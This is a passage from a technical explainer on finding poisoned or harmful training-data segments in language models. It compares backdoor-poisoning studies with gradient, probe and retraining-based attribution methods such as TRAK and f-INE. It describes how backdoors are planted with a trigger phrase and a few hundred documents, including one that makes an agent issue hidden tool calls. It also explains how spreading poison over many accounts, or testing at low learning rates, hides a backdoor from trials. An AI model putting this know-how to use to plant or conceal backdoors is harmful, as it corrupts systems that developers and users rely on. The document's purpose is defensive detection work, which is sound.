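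For some attacks, the poison's share of the data hardly matters. The clearest example is the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They used three different numbers of poisoned documents and three seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

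Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between. This happened even though the poisoned share of the training text was more than 20 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. By the formula they fitted to these results, keeping the same success rate with 100 times as much data requires only three or four more poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas could fit their data about as well.

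The averaging model can show why dilution fails here. Suppose the regulator's model keeps a separate average for readings that carry a rare code, and only the doctored sensor uses that code. The doctored readings are 1/*K* of the dataset but all of the data behind that average, so adding honest sensors doesn't change it. A backdoor's trigger works like the rare code. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the attacker's response.

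A neural network doesn't compute such an average in a single step, which may be why one poisoned document isn't enough. Each document moves the model only part of the way, so the attack needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. Souly and colleagues propose this explanation but leave it for further study. It fits their observation that putting many poisoned examples in the same training step makes each of them less effective.

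Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a related effect mathematically. In their setup, an attacker poisons a classifier by adding a trigger to a share π of the training examples in one class and changing their labels. If the model is linear, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows as π^(−1/2) when π shrinks. If the model can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). With 100 times less poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about three times as strong against the other. The share still matters in this theory, so it doesn't fully explain why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant as the dataset grows, but it shows why tests with linear models underestimate the danger to neural networks. For both models, the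 change in accuracy on clean inputs shrinks at least as fast as π², so measuring it is almost no help in detecting the attack when the share is small.

The number of documents an attack needs depends on the behaviour and the training method. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in 161 runs to plant backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

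Small backgrounds therefore don't magnify the harm from a backdoor as they do a sensor's bias. A segment with 100 poisoned documents may be harmless both as 1/16 of a trial and as 1/10,000 of the full dataset, while a segment with 1,000 may be dangerous in both. A trial can still reveal the backdoor in the second segment if the developer tests for the right behaviour. But a language model trained from scratch on a small background may write gibberish with or without the trigger, so a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish would have no measurable effect. Fine-tuning a model that already writes well avoids this problem.

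The trial is most misleading when the attacker spreads the poisoned documents over many accounts. Suppose 50 of 10,000 accounts contain five poisoned documents each, and 250 such documents are enough to plant the backdoor. A trial that adds one of these accounts to 15 random others contains 5.4 poisoned documents on average, which is far too few. Each account looks harmless in every trial and makes up a tiny share of the full dataset, but the full dataset contains all 250 documents, enough for the attack to work.

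Later training can remove a backdoor that a trial correctly detects. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German, then trained the model to answer German questions in English, which almost eliminated the switching. This training targeted the exact behaviour planted, so a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't count on the same result.

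The low learning rates that make ordinary comparisons more reliable can also hide a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A trial at a low learning rate might therefore show no backdoor in a segment that would create one at the normal rate. A developer can use low learning rates to compare general quality, but should test for backdoors at the learning rate planned for the final model.

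## Can the effect be estimated without retraining?

Each trial described so far requires training one or two models, which is expensive for a large language model. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, retrained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 for each set of data they removed, and studied only one harmful behaviour in depth because of the expense. Gradient methods avoid most of this work by calculating how each segment's data would change an existing model's parameters.

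### Gradients instead of training runs

The gradient of a loss records how fast the loss rises as each parameter of the model increases. Let *g*_S be the average gradient over the suspect segment's data, *g*_q the gradient of the loss on a trusted item, and η the learning rate. By the first term of the one-step formula in the previous section, a training step on the segment changes the loss on the trusted item by about

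$$-\eta\, g_q\cdot g_S$$

If the result is positive, the step makes the model worse on that item and the segment looks harmful. Methods based on gradient similarity rank data by this product. TracIn sums it over several checkpoints saved during training, and LESS adapts TracIn to language models. Influence functions, an older technique from robust statistics, estimate how the best parameters would change if the segment were given slightly more or less weight. Their formula replaces η with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

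Estimating the effect without retraining is attractive for large datasets, as the regulator's 1,000 sensors illustrate. The honest sensors average 50, the doctored one reads 60, and the model predicts 50.01. Retraining without the doctored sensor improves the squared error by only 0.0001. But a training step on the doctored readings raises the trusted error by 0.40η, while a step on an honest sensor's readings lowers it by 0.0004η. The doctored sensor's score is 999 times as large in magnitude, and variation between training runs can't obscure the difference because both scores come from the same model.

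An inaccurate trusted set can still reverse the sign of a score. If the trusted readings average 50.02 instead of 50, the doctored sensor's score becomes −0.40η and it looks helpful. When single readings have a standard deviation of 1, reducing the standard error of the trusted average to 0.01 takes about 10,000 readings. The doctored sensor's score is still unusually large in magnitude, so a developer should look at segments with extreme scores of either sign.

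### Cost and accuracy

One pass over the data is enough to score every segment, since a segment's score is the average of its examples' scores. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model and only the gradients of its last four blocks of layers. Larger models take longer. *LoRIF* needed about 70 hours for 2.2 million examples with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 180 to 200 hours for 3.8 million with a 70-billion-parameter one. The stored gradients can be reused for new test items, and scoring 1,000 of these with the larger model took 4 to 14 minutes.

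The scores are only moderately accurate. A common check is to retrain on random subsets of the data and compare the models' actual outputs with the outputs the scores predict. For GPT2-small, the rank correlations in *LoRIF* ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, depending mostly on how heavily the method compressed the gradients. The leave-one-out validation with paired seeds, described earlier, gave a similar figure of about 0.4.

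Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different interventions rather than from error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that a gradient step, a small change in weight and a complete removal are different interventions, each with its own correct ranking. They computed several of these rankings for a simple classifier of clothing images. The ranking by a single gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by influence functions. The rankings by removal and by extra weight also became less similar as the extra weight grew. A developer who wants to know what removing a segment would do should therefore judge a gradient score by how well it predicts the effect of removal.

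Redundancy is also a problem when estimating the effect without retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that such scores are less accurate for language models when there are redundant documents or documents that merely resemble the relevant ones.

### f-INE: influence as a guessing game

Panda and colleagues designed f-INE to account for training variance. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a segment is included in training, and an observer then sees a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on a test item. The more easily the observer can tell whether the segment was included, the more influence the segment has. The idea comes from privacy auditing, which measures how much a model reveals about its training data.

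The guesser can make two kinds of error. Let α be the chance of guessing "removed" when the segment was present, and β the chance of guessing "present" when it was removed. A stricter cut-off for guessing "removed" lowers α but raises β, so a full description of the segment's influence is a curve of β against α.

The two data points from earlier have the same average effect. Removing the first always gains 0.1 points of accuracy, while removing the second gains 1 point in one run out of ten. Suppose training variance adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the guesser detects the first removal from a single run 37% of the time and the second 28% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the figures are 0.5% and 10%. Which point counts as more influential therefore depends on the false alarm rate the guesser accepts.

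Curves that cross can't rank segments, so Panda and colleagues reduce each curve to one number:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A segment with influence μ is as hard to detect as a shift of μ standard deviations in a normally distributed measurement, and the sign of μ gives the direction of the shift. In the ResNet-50 example, the bad segment lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, and training variance gave accuracy a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so μ has a magnitude of 0.5. From a single run, the best guesser would be right about 60% of the time at that magnitude and 93% of the time at a μ of 3.

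The justification for using a single number, μ, is that training consists of many small steps. Panda and colleagues prove that when each step reveals very little about the segment, the combined curve approaches the one for two normal distributions with equal spread, much as sums of random numbers approach a normal distribution. But for the finished model, their composition result is an upper limit, so effects like that of the second point remain possible. A single μ also describes some data badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found handwritten digits whose removal greatly changed the variance between runs but barely changed the mean, which they confirmed by retraining.

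Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of trainings with and without the segment. f-INE estimates it from one run:

1. Train for one pass over the full dataset, including the suspect segment.
2. Draw a random batch of other data, add the segment, and measure how similar the gradients of this batch are to the gradient of the test item.
3. Do the same with a random batch that lacks the segment.
4. Subtract the similarity measured on a second model trained alongside the first, which makes results from successive passes less dependent on each other.
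5. Repeat after every pass, which produces one list of numbers with the segment and one without.
6. Try every cut-off between the two lists, calculate μ for each, and keep the value that is largest in size.

Both lists come from models that have trained on the suspect segment, so the method doesn't compare models trained with and without it. It measures whether the segment's gradients stand out from those of a random batch. Keeping the largest μ also gives harmless segments nonzero scores by chance, so a developer would need to calibrate the threshold on legitimate segments, as in the paired test.

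### How stable and how useful are f-INE's scores?

To test consistency, Panda and colleagues trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. Existing methods gave the first of these images a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Across several seeds, f-INE selected much more similar sets of influential images than influence functions, TracIn or TRAK did.

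f-INE's greater stability didn't always make it much better at finding bad data. With 20% of the digits mislabelled, it beat influence functions by 3.8% and TRAK by 13.9% at finding the errors, but beat TracIn by only 0.05%.

In the poisoning experiment, Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a small instruction dataset, then fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. They then ranked all the training examples by influence on ten test questions per topic. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased Biden instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% for a random ranking. Over three seeds, the relative variation of f-INE's scores was on average 64% lower than that of LESS.

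One poisoned example, a short story about Biden's childhood with a few cynical remarks, scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. Its gradients were unremarkable on average but stood out at a few of the 100 saved stages of training. LESS missed the example because it averages over the stages.

These results are for single examples. The definition of μ also covers groups, so a developer could score a whole account at once, but the experiment didn't include this. It measured how much of the planted poison the ranking found, but the model wasn't retrained to see whether removing the top-ranked examples eliminated the bias.

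### TRAK: gradients averaged over random subsets

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) combines gradient scores with the random subsets used earlier in place of paired trials. It trains several models, each on a random subset of the data, and treats each model as approximately linear in its parameters, which turns it into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. It then compresses the gradients by random projection, applies a standard formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression, averages the results over the models, and sets small scores to zero.

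Averaging over several models reduces the noise from random seeds, even if they are all trained on the same data. Park and colleagues use random subsets instead because they handle duplicated and redundant examples better. Small random backgrounds have the same advantage over the full dataset. For poisoned segments, it would make sense to leave out whole segments at a time, so that some of the models are trained without a given suspect segment.

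On small photographs and a language task, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models as well as datamodels did, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Influence functions and TracIn were about as fast as TRAK but predicted much less accurately. Training a handful of subset models therefore seems well worthwhile if enough computation is available.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to save compute is to train one network on the full dataset, then keep most of it fixed and retrain only the last layer for each subset. Feldman and Zhang tried this on CIFAR-100, training 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets, which was 720 times faster than training whole networks. They identified only 38 memorised images this way, compared with 18,099 using full retraining. They also identified 457 influential pairs of training and test images, but the images in most of these pairs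 did not look alike.

The accuracies suggest that it failed because the fixed layers had already learned from the images that each subset was supposed to leave out. Networks retrained completely on 70% of the data reached 72.3% accuracy, but those with only a new last layer reached 75.8%, practically the same as the network trained on everything. A developer who fine-tunes a model with and without a suspect segment runs the same risk if the starting model has already trained on that segment. Both fine-tuned models may then show the harm, with almost no difference between them. Starting from weights saved before the suspect data entered the training avoids this problem.

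### Tests against retraining in 2026

The best evidence on whole segments comes from Xiao and Aranguri. After OLMo 2 had learned to follow instructions from examples, a later stage of its training used 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one to prefer and one to avoid. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the other refused. An automated process had produced these pairs; nobody had added them deliberately. The resulting model obeyed 7.6% of harmful requests that came with a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

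Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by gradient similarity (LESS), by an AI judge's toxicity ratings, and by a probe that compares the model's internal activations on the two responses with those typical of the bad behaviour. They removed the worst pairs and retrained. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. For the last row, they instead removed whole segments, dropping all data from four of the twenty language models that had written the responses. For each ranking, these were the four whose preferred responses were most over-represented among the worst 3,000 pairs.

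| Data removed | Random | Gradient | AI judge | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 12,000 pairs | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 30,000 pairs | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Four source models | – | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Gradient scores worked well for the first 12,000 pairs, but removing 30,000 undid most of the benefit. The random removals differed from one another by 1.5 points, so small differences between methods may be noise. The probe was also the cheapest, at about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

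For every ranking, removing whole source models worked at least as well as removing the worst 30,000 pairs, and with a variant of the probe the rate fell to 1.2%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems hardly changed. However, the baseline was a model trained on all the data, not one trained without four random sources, so part of the drop may have come from losing so much data. The over-represented sources included well-known models such as GPT-4o and Gemma, so this is another case of harmful data without a malicious supplier.

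Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of their examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses, then retrained three small models with three seeds each. The success rate of an automated attack on the models' safeguards fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the 20% that an AI judge rated worst resulted in rates of 47.3%, 39% and 46%, respectively. The gradient similarity scores came from a smaller Qwen model, so they carried over to other models to some extent. These data weren't deliberately poisoned, and most looked harmless.

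Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave even on tasks unrelated to programming. In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues used gradients to distinguish 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 similar examples of secure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model.

Even the weaker figure could be useful for segments. If the scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, the average of 100 insecure examples would exceed the average of 100 secure ones 99.6% of the time. Examples from one source usually share a style and a subject, so their errors are not independent and the gain from averaging will be smaller.

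Other comparisons with retraining are narrower. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained without the top-ranked examples for only four test samples. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters poison from datasets that combine several kinds of input, retrained after removing different sets of examples. It concluded that a feature can help choose which examples to remove together even if it doesn't reproduce their individual influence ranking, so such a feature is good enough for making a shortlist.

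Most of these methods need examples of the misbehaviour. *GradSentry* (2026) examines the internal structure of each training example's gradient instead of comparing it with a known failure. This structure is more irregular for backdoor examples than for clean ones, so developers who don't know the trigger might be able to use the method as a first screen, at least for fine-tuning data.

### Shortlist with scores, confirm by retraining

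These scores are best used to choose which segments to retest. With 10,000 segments, the earlier two-stage design trained 13,300 small models to find the worst 300, then tested those on 20 shared backgrounds. The first stage processed 20 times as much data as the full dataset contains, and the second processed about 10 times as much as the full dataset. Replacing the first stage with gradient scores requires roughly one pass over the data, which cuts the total data processed by about two thirds.

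The shortlist should include segments with unusually large positive or negative scores. It can also help to count how many of a segment's examples are among the worst in the whole dataset, as Xiao and Aranguri did, because an average can hide a few bad posts in a large account. The retests need to use the same measure of harm as the scores and start from weights that were not trained on any shortlisted segment.

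A shortlist can also leave out harmful segments, and retesting only the listed ones won't find them. The developer can also retest 100 random unlisted segments, which requires training 2,000 more small models. If three turn out to be harmful, about 3% of the unlisted segments probably are too. If none do, the 95% upper confidence limit is still about 3%, or about 290 harmful segments among the 9,700 unlisted ones.
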